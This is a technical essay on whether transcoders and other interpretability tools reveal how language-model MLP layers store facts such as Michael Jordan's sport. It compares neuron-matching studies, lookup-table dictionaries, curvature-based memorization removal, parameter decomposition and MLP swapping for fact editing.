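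One weakness of the method is that a transcoder can artificially reduce the Jacobian mismatch by giving some latents large weights and very negative biases. These latents are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty, but they still contribute large gradients. Superposition causes a different problem. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects one large component in the Jacobian for that feature and nine small ones for the neurons' other roles. Matching the Jacobian perfectly would mean copying these side effects too. In a layer that stores facts as an associative memory, the side effects would include small parts of many other facts, so it would be hard to decide how much mismatch to allow.

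### When a datapoint feature is correct

Olah stresses that datapoint features are fine if they reflect the underlying model, and he thinks models very likely do memorize some inputs. If the layer contained a neuron computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), the same latent would match both its output and its Jacobian. So finding a latent for a particular input doesn't show whether the layer has memorized that input.

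Both conditions for datapoint features hold for famous names, because the names are common in the training text and transcoders have a sparsity penalty. Two imaginary layers could write the same output for Michael Jordan in different ways. One has separate neurons for "Michael" and "Jordan", which write the vectors u and w. The other has a single neuron for the full name, which writes u + w.

| Input | Layer with separate neurons | Layer with one neuron for Jordan |
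|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | u + w | u + w |
| Michael Duncan | u | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | w | 0 |

A transcoder could use a "Michael Jordan" latent for either layer. To imitate the layer with separate neurons, it would also need latents for "Michael without Jordan" and "Jordan without Michael". It would then match the layer's output exactly in all three cases with only one latent active each time, while copying the layer's own neurons would take two active latents on Michael Jordan. The sparser version is accurate and easy to read, but it makes it look as if the layer has stored an individual when it has only processed two words.

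The language model as a whole must have memorized Jordan's sport, but this doesn't show what each layer does. An early layer might mostly process the parts of the name, while a later one responds to the whole. The transcoder for each layer could still have a latent labelled "Michael Jordan".

### How much room does accuracy leave?

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested how well a transcoder recovers known units. They trained a small language model on simple children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to fire on any token. They then trained a transcoder on the middle layer, with as many latents as the layer had neurons and the same sparsity, so it could in principle have copied the layer exactly.

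The transcoder's normalized error was only about 1%. But when the researchers paired each neuron with the most similar latent, the average cosine similarity was 0.56 for the input vectors and 0.71 for the output vectors. A perfect copy would score 1, and random vectors would score roughly 0.24 (a rough calculation, not a figure from the paper). The input vectors matter more for facts because they determine which names a latent responds to. An SAE trained on the layer's output scored only 0.46 for the output vectors. The stories contain little world knowledge, so the experiment measures how well transcoders recover neurons in general, not how well they recover stored facts.

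A transcoder's initial encoder vectors can also greatly change the latents it learns, and therefore its account of the layer, with little effect on accuracy. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, starting some with random encoder vectors and others with vectors copied from the layer's neurons plus a little noise. After training, 11% of the latents had an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron with the random start, compared with 92% with the neuron start. In one comparison, the fraction of variance unexplained was 0.195 with the random start and 0.209 with the neuron start.

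### Which latents have a counterpart in the MLP?

Researchers usually prefer latents to neurons because latents are easier to interpret. Paulo and colleagues note that SAE latents score much better than neurons on automated interpretability tests, even when the tests use only the most active neurons. But as noted earlier, some transcoder latents are close copies of neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the latents of 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the neurons those transcoders replace. In these models' gated MLP layers, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and a different input direction produces each sign, so they counted each neuron as two units. They called a latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, to the same neuron.

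The share of active latents that matched a neuron varied widely between transcoders. These examples use the 0.7 threshold and average over the layers in each half of the model:

| Transcoder | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, sparser version | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 2B (cross-layer) | 43% | 35% |

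The share was higher in the second half of the layers for 11 of the 13 transcoders, but it was above 50% there for only seven. The sharp contrast between early and late layers in Gemma 3 4B therefore doesn't hold for the whole set.

The latents that didn't match neurons had less in common with the MLP. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's was about 0.3. It was also about 0.3 when only the latents that matched neurons were kept, but about 0.05 when only the others were kept. The unmatched latents also depended more on their random starting values. In TopK transcoders, the median cosine similarity between their encoder vectors and those starting values was 0.48, compared with almost zero for the matched latents.

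Comparing transcoders trained from different random starts gave a less clear result. In the narrowest TopK transcoder, more than three quarters of the latents that recurred in a second run matched a neuron, but in the widest just under half did. The researchers also tested JumpReLU transcoders, in which each latent fires only above a learned threshold. In one with 262,000 latents, about 67,000 recurred and only 13,000 matched a neuron, so at least 54,000 recurred without matching one. The paper does not explain these latents. So the claim that only neuron features are stable does not hold for every kind of transcoder.

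### What do phrases suggest about names?

Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiment with 1,500 two-token phrases, such as "social security", is the closest test case to names. The result given earlier was for one transcoder, and others did much worse. The table shows how often the best unit for a phrase, chosen from layers 0 to 5, responded most strongly to text that contained it:

| Units | Phrase found in the top example |
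|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, public transcoder | 75.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B, Matryoshka TopK transcoder | 21.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B, ordinary TopK transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, neurons in routed experts | 20.1% |

Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer contains 128 small networks, called experts, and a router selects eight of them for each token. The model has far more neurons than a dense model that uses similar compute, so more of them can specialize.

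The two Qwen transcoders imitate the same model, and their best latents were about equally good at distinguishing a full phrase from text with only one of its words. They differ mainly in that the Matryoshka version also trains smaller subsets of its latents to reconstruct the output on their own. This raised the share from 2.6% to 21.7%, so whether a phrase gets its own latent depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained. A latent for "Michael Jordan" could also be a product of the transcoder's training.

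No published study seems to have repeated these comparisons on latents for people, so applying them to facts is an inference. In Pythia, name lookup happens in early layers, and transcoder latents match neurons least often in early layers. In attribution graphs, neuron features made up at most a third of the nodes in the first third of the layers. For Gemma 3 4B, this share fell from 25% to 13% after pruning to the most influential nodes. A latent for Michael Jordan therefore probably doesn't correspond to one neuron. If the other results carry over, it might also contribute little to matching the layer's Jacobian, and a TopK transcoder trained from another random start might not learn it again.

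This inference has gaps. The comparison between random starts used layer 22 of 34, not an early layer. None of the 13 transcoders was for Pythia, whose MLP layers have no gates. The entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B suggest that some entity latents may match a neuron.

### A spread-out feature would match no single neuron

If the layer works as an associative memory, a latent's failure to match a neuron is weak evidence that it doesn't show the model's mechanism. A good latent for Michael Jordan would then correspond to a pattern across many neurons and not closely resemble any single one.

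Korznikov and colleagues produced this situation deliberately by training an ordinary dense MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer with 8,192. When one of the original neurons was active, 80% of the dense layer's associated activity was spread over about 20 neurons. Each dense neuron, in turn, drew 80% of its activity from about 150 original neurons. One dense neuron responded to body parts, time expressions and two kinds of continuation after particular words. The original neurons were real parts of the computation being copied, but searching the dense layer for single neurons that matched them would have missed most of them.

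The phrase experiment supports the same conclusion. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron for a phrase had an average ROC AUC of 0.891, and eight neurons together reached 0.991. One transcoder latent scored 0.988. The MLP's neurons therefore contain the information about the phrase, but it is spread across several of them. The probe doesn't show that the model uses the information in this form.

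Shabalin and Piotrowski also describe a latent that seems to combine neurons usefully. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active. One responds to both "red" and "transparent", one to colors in general, and one to similar-sounding word pieces such as "ted" and "red". Their TopK transcoder had a latent that fired only on "red". A weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the latent's decoder vector, compared with 0.73 for the closest single neuron. But they are unsure how far the model itself represents "red" this way. They also did not study combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons, which are more likely for a large table of facts.

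### Two transcoders can disagree about memorization

Gemma 2 2B's memorization of the MIT software license is an example of how much the choice of tool can matter. The model predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* builds attribution graphs for this prediction with both per-layer transcoders and a CLT.

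With per-layer transcoders, some latents promoted forms of "sell" and others promoted present-tense verbs, and together they made "sell" nearly certain. Memorization looked like a small correction to ordinary grammar. In the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph, the latents that promoted "sell" connected mainly to latents in the first two layers, which suggested a direct lookup without grammar.

The verb latents also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented license. The CLT had no counterpart to them. Shabalin and Piotrowski add some indirect evidence against CLTs. In two public CLTs, latents that wrote more to later layers bore less resemblance to any neuron.

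Still, the license researchers accept that the CLT could be right in this case. The model might memorize the text through a shallow lookup, and the intermediate steps that the per-layer transcoders show might be artifacts. The researchers also mention, without explaining why, that CLTs fail on memorized sequences, which should be the simplest to represent.

### Tests that could separate the cases

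A first test could use crossed names and apply the non-linear excess from the athlete study to the layer's whole output instead of one neuron. In the table of imaginary layers, the excess for Michael Jordan is (u + w) − w − u + 0 = 0 in the layer with separate neurons and u + w in the layer with one Jordan neuron. If the real layer's excess is close to zero in the direction that the "Michael Jordan" latent writes, the layer isn't responding to the full name, even if the latent makes it look that way. Checking the transcoder's error on crossed names isn't enough, because a transcoder with extra latents can get them all right. A large excess wouldn't prove that the layer stores facts about Jordan, because Pythia's MLP layers separated unknown names that shared a token about as much as known ones.

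Researchers could control for this by inserting an invented name, unknown to the language model, many times into the transcoder's training text without retraining the language model. If the transcoder learned a latent for that name, repetition alone could produce one, and a latent for Michael Jordan would not be evidence of a stored fact. Researchers could also vary how often each real name appears and how strong the sparsity penalty is. By analogy with the toy model, a latent that exists mainly to reduce the sparsity penalty should disappear when the name is rare or the penalty is weak, while a latent needed to reproduce the layer's output should be harder to remove.

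A narrow test would change the input only from one name towards another, such as from "Jordan" to "Duncan", and measure the effect on the probe directions for several facts. This would be more informative than comparing full Jacobians on names, because a layer's output can change in many directions that have nothing to do with the person. If one latent supplies everything the transcoder writes about Jordan, a small change of this kind must strengthen or weaken all those facts in the same proportion. The layer itself might lose "basketball" and "1984" at different rates, because in Pythia different neurons mattered for different facts about Jordan.

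Agreement between transcoders trained from different random initializations would help rule out arbitrary latents. The shared latents could still be datapoint features, because every run would involve the same repeated names and the same pressure to keep few latents active.

Intervening on the model would be a more direct test. Researchers could approximate the Jordan latent with a combination of neurons, as in the "red" example, remove that combination from the MLP and check whether the model loses Jordan's facts but keeps other people's. They should also test latents in groups, as Shabalin and Piotrowski's arithmetic experiment shows. In a transcoder for Llama 3.1 8B, 87 latents wrote to the output directions that the model uses for addition. Removing the 63 that closely matched neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and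 Piotrowski regard them as artifacts of training. However, removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, which suggests that the 24 matter once the others are gone.

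## How can researchers work with a model whose lookups they cannot decompose?

After failing to decompose the athlete lookup, Google DeepMind's team recommended treating the early MLP layers as a black box. Other researchers have added explicit tables to sparse dictionaries, looked for memorization in the weights, or built models that keep facts in a separate module. None of these methods explains how an ordinary MLP layer maps "Michael Jordan" to "basketball", but each helps answer other questions.

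### Treating the lookup as a black box

The team suggests describing the early layers only by their output, the multi-token embedding, and then studying which attributes it contains and which later circuits read them. Researchers already treat ordinary token embeddings this way. A single token's vector is a row in a table, so there is no computation to explain, but its directions can still have a meaning.

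The comparison with a token table is limited because the table has about 50,000 rows, while the early layers can receive vastly more strings of tokens. The team thinks the comparison still works here because the names of known entities are a much smaller set.

The team gives two reasons why treating the lookup as a black box loses little. The early layers are mostly insensitive to the text before a name, so they can do little there besides supply facts. The team also expects most of the computation that matters for safety to happen in the middle and late layers. In a comment on the study, Lawrence Chan similarly hoped that researchers might recognize the circuits that use the facts behind a dangerous capability, even if nobody can list those facts or say how the model stores them. Another comment compares this to AlphaGo, a Go-playing program whose strength comes largely from a search procedure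 that people understand, although its neural networks are opaque.

The main objection, which the team itself raises, is that researchers who don't know the mechanism can't easily verify that they have found every fact the layers supply. A probe detects only attributes that someone thought to test for, and even very large SAEs lack latents for many rare concepts. The team replies that researchers can keep only the facts they know about and measure how much of the model's performance on representative text remains.

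That check works for common facts, but rare ones barely affect an average, so it offers little reassurance about a rare fact that triggers dangerous behaviour. In LLaMA and Qwen, the lookup is also not fully self-contained, because later tokens often pick up information about an entity before its vector is complete.

### Giving the dictionary a table of its own

If memorized phrases use up a dictionary's latents, one remedy is to store the phrases elsewhere. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) estimates that 35% to 45% of the latents in a public SAE for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens. Almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs. Dooms and Wilhelm attribute this to the training data, in which some short phrases occur more than a million times as often as others.

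Their solution adds one term to the SAE's output:

â = W_dec f(a) + b_dec + W_lookup(t)

Here a is the activation vector, f(a) holds the latents' activations, and W_lookup(t) is a learned vector for the current token t. Before training, this vector starts as the activation the model produces for the token without any context. The latents then only have to represent what the context adds.

In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, SAEs with the table reconstructed activations as well as ordinary ones while using about 25% fewer active latents. Across layers 5 to 11, they reached the ordinary SAEs' final accuracy 6 to 10 times faster. In Pythia 1.4B, substituting the SAE's output at layer 12 raised the model's loss by 4.5% with the table and 7.6% without it, although the researchers trained these SAEs only briefly. In a blind comparison, the latents of a TopK SAE scored 1.7 for complexity without the table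 and 3.0 with it, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). That comparison covered only 20 latents per SAE, and Dooms and Wilhelm advise caution.

A table of single tokens helps little with facts about people, because "Jordan" has the same row whoever the text is about. Names need a table of phrases, which Dooms and Wilhelm leave to future work and consider mostly an engineering problem. The storage would be manageable, since a million names at 2,560 numbers per row, as in Pythia 2.8B, would take about 2.6 billion numbers. A million transcoder latents would take twice as many, because each latent also needs an encoder vector, while the table finds its row from the tokens.

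A transcoder with such a table would label Michael Jordan's entry as memorized, whereas an ordinary latent might suggest a mechanism that the layer doesn't have. But the table's output depends on the text, not on the model's activations. If a researcher replaced the vector at "Jordan" with the one for Tim Duncan, the MLP layer would respond to Duncan while the table still returned Jordan's row. The table would therefore fail in the interventions that test whether a transcoder shares the model's mechanism.

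*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) also argues that SAEs trained on single tokens favor surface features, but its remedy is to train them on chunks of text. This may bring out broader meanings, but it doesn't give memorized names their own features.

### Finding memorization in the weights

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has tried to separate memorization from general computation without identifying any features. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) use loss curvature, which measures how sharply a model's loss rises when its weights move in a given direction.

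For a single memorized passage, the curvature is high because a small change to the right weights ruins the recitation. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage in 10,000 and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every passage. Their averages are 0.01 and 1, so the memorizing direction is almost flat when averaged over the whole dataset.

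To estimate these averages for a weight matrix W, the researchers collect the layer's inputs a and the gradients g at its output, then average aaᵀ into a matrix A and ggᵀ into a matrix G. If u_i and v_j are eigenvectors of G and A, with eigenvalues λ_i and μ_j, they can write

W = sum over all i and j of (u_iᵀ W v_j) u_i v_jᵀ

and estimate the curvature of each term as λ_i μ_j. They keep the terms with the highest curvature until these account for a chosen share of the total, and delete the others. In OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, they kept 60% in two of the three MLP matrices of layers 23 to 25. The edit affected different abilities very differently:

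| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Fact recall therefore lies between recitation and reasoning. Accuracy fell most on rarer kinds of facts. It dropped by 78% relative to the original model on the CEOs of companies, but changed by at most a few points on countries' largest cities. The ordering by frequency is approximate and comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. This pattern fits the idea that common kinds of facts rely on weights the model also uses for many other things, while rare kinds depend on directions it uses for little else.

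But the edited layers come late in the model, and Pythia looks up names in its early layers. The edit may have reduced fact recall by damaging the circuits that select and read an attribute, leaving the lookup table intact. Curvature may not be essential either, since a simpler edit that removes the weakest singular directions of the weight matrices suppressed memorized text almost equally well. Both edits also had side effects. The curvature edit raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 19.0 to 22.8.

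The same method worked well on an image classifier that had memorized random labels for 10% of its training images. After the edit, it gave the memorized label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the correct label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Like the transformers that memorized wrong sums, the classifier could still compute the right answer. A model can't compute an athlete's sport this way, so it has no other means of producing the answer once the memorized one is deleted.

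### Splitting the weights into parts

The curvature edit sorts weights in bulk and cannot show which direction belongs to which fact. Parameter decomposition aims for that finer resolution. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

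W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

A second network estimates which subcomponents matter on each input. Training then removes the others, wholly or partly, and penalizes any change in the model's output. An adversary chooses the combination of removals that changes the output most, so a subcomponent counts as unnecessary only if the model can do without it in every combination. This tests mechanism much more strictly than a transcoder's loss, which compares only outputs.

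Bushnaq and colleagues report that their subcomponents balance sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders did under standard training, and that the subcomponents are about as interpretable as transcoder latents. They trace circuits for gendered possessive pronouns and for closing brackets, and edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. These tasks have more structure than a table of athletes does.

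The method seems at first to suit a lookup table. An associative memory is a sum of such pieces, because each fact adds one matrix vkᵀ. The decomposition can also contain more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Looking up Jordan would require only Jordan's piece.

An adversary who chooses which facts to delete, however, can make a wrong answer outscore the correct one. In a linear memory with 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 facts, cross-talk normally changes a wrong answer's score by about √100,000 / 1,000, or 0.3, while the correct answer scores about 1. But the adversary can delete the facts that lower the wrong answer's score and keep the 50,000 or so that raise it. Each of these adds about 0.0006 on average, for a total of about 32. To stay faithful under such deletions, the decomposition would have to count many unrelated facts as necessary for Jordan's sport. This is a rough calculation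 for an idealized memory, not a published result, but it suggests that a densely packed table may have no decomposition that is both sparse and faithful in this strict sense.

The forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says the paper's approach is more or less ready for models people care about. A commenter doubted that transformers are sparse enough for it but conceded that small ones might still have sparse explanations.

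*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* applies a less compute-intensive version to memorized data. It finds the components that matter on chosen inputs and leaves everything else in one large catch-all component. In a 12-block transformer, this made it possible to delete and rewire memorized sequences with negligible effects on other inputs. That would be useful for a canary string, or for a fact someone already knows to look for. The method doesn't produce a complete inventory, since the catch-all component could contain any number of other facts.

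### Building models that keep facts apart

Developers can also decide in advance where a model keeps its facts. *FactorEngram* (2026) describes a family of lookup modules that convert the last few tokens into a row number, adjust the contents of that row for context and add them to the model's computation. The row number depends only on the tokens, not on the model's internal state. DeepSeek's Engram, introduced in 2026, works this way. It hashes phrases to find vectors, which it adds to the residual stream. For "Michael Jordan", such a module could supply a multi-token embedding directly, and anyone could look up the row it came from.

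Rows are not always easy to interpret. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 2.5 billion possible pairs, so a table with a million rows would assign 2,500 pairs to each row on average. Most pairs never occur in text, but some real names would have to share a row. Each row is also a vector, so researchers would have to probe it for "basketball" as they would any other vector.

Adding a table does not guarantee that the facts end up in it. *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (2026) compares transformers with and without a related module called Chorus to find how large an ordinary model must be to match the loss of one with a table. That comparison measures how much the table helps reduce loss, but a model with a table could reach the same loss while its MLP layers still memorize many names.

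If the table takes over the names, the remaining MLP layers should become easier to decompose, because a transcoder would need fewer entity latents. Researchers could check this by training identical transcoders on two models with equal loss, one with a table and one without, and comparing the errors at the last token of people's names. Switching off the table would also show how many facts remain in the rest of the model.

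Some memory modules are neural networks rather than tables. *Memory Decoder* (2025) compresses a large store of text into a small network that plugs into a language model. For one rare fact, it gave the relevant token a probability of 98.65%, compared with 1.57% from the base model. This separates the memory from the language model, but researchers would still have to decompose the memory network.

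### Swapping the MLP

Garcia and colleagues show how researchers could edit a model's facts if they were stored completely separately from the rest of the language. They trained a one-layer transformer on sentences about 16,384 books and their authors, with 16 phrasings per fact. Its feedforward block had two parts: a frozen MLP that already stored all the facts, and a very simple linear map for the rest of the language. A small router learned how to mix them. To edit the facts, they trained a new MLP on the revised list and swapped it for the old one, without adjusting anything else.

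They compared this with MEMIT, ROME and AlphaEdit, which change the existing weights. The table shows the results after they assigned new authors to 10% of the books. The score is the harmonic mean of the other three columns, so a method has to do well on all three to score well.

| Method | New answers | New answers, rephrased question | Unedited facts kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP swapping | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
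| AlphaEdit | 48.2% | 48.2% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| MEMIT | 0.4% | 0.3% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| ROME | 83.4% | 83.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

According to the paper's introduction, earlier methods score as low as about 30%, which doesn't match these figures. The competing methods' results also depend on the MLP. When the researchers repeated the test with a constructed MLP twice as wide, the best competing method scored 84.7%, and swapping still scored above 98%.

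ROME inserted most of the new answers but destroyed nearly all the old ones, while MEMIT preserved the old answers but inserted almost none of the new ones. Both failures would be expected if every fact shares weights with thousands of others. Swapping avoids the conflict by storing the whole list from scratch.

That is also its main limitation, because it requires a complete list of what the MLP stores. Nobody has such a list for a pretrained language model, and black-boxing did not solve the problem of compiling one. The toy model also avoids the hardest part of name lookup, since each title and each author is a single token.

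An MLP trained only to rank the correct author first did so every time on its own, but the transformer reached only about 90% accuracy with it. The researchers had to train the MLP to reproduce each author's full vector. A replacement for a language model's early layers would probably have to match their output vectors similarly closely, since many later circuits use them.

Swapping leaves the MLP's weights as dense and hard to read as before, but the researchers know what the MLP contains because they chose the contents. The part outside the MLP is easy to understand only because they restricted it to a simple linear map, which was enough for 16 sentence patterns but would not be enough for ordinary language.

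### Asking why instead of how

It is sometimes useful to know which training text taught the model a fact, and influence functions try to identify that text. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach, breaking Pythia's predictions down into contributions from individual training sequences at checkpoints from the start of training to step 130,000. It then tests whether these contributions predict which sequences the model memorizes, using measures such as how closely a prediction aligns with the update from the matching sequence.

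If a model gives an athlete the wrong sport, this kind of analysis could identify the misleading article, which a developer could correct or remove before training the next model. It would work best for a canary string or an obscure player who appears in a handful of documents. For Michael Jordan, it would probably spread the credit over thousands of texts, and even a perfect list of them wouldn't show which weights to change.
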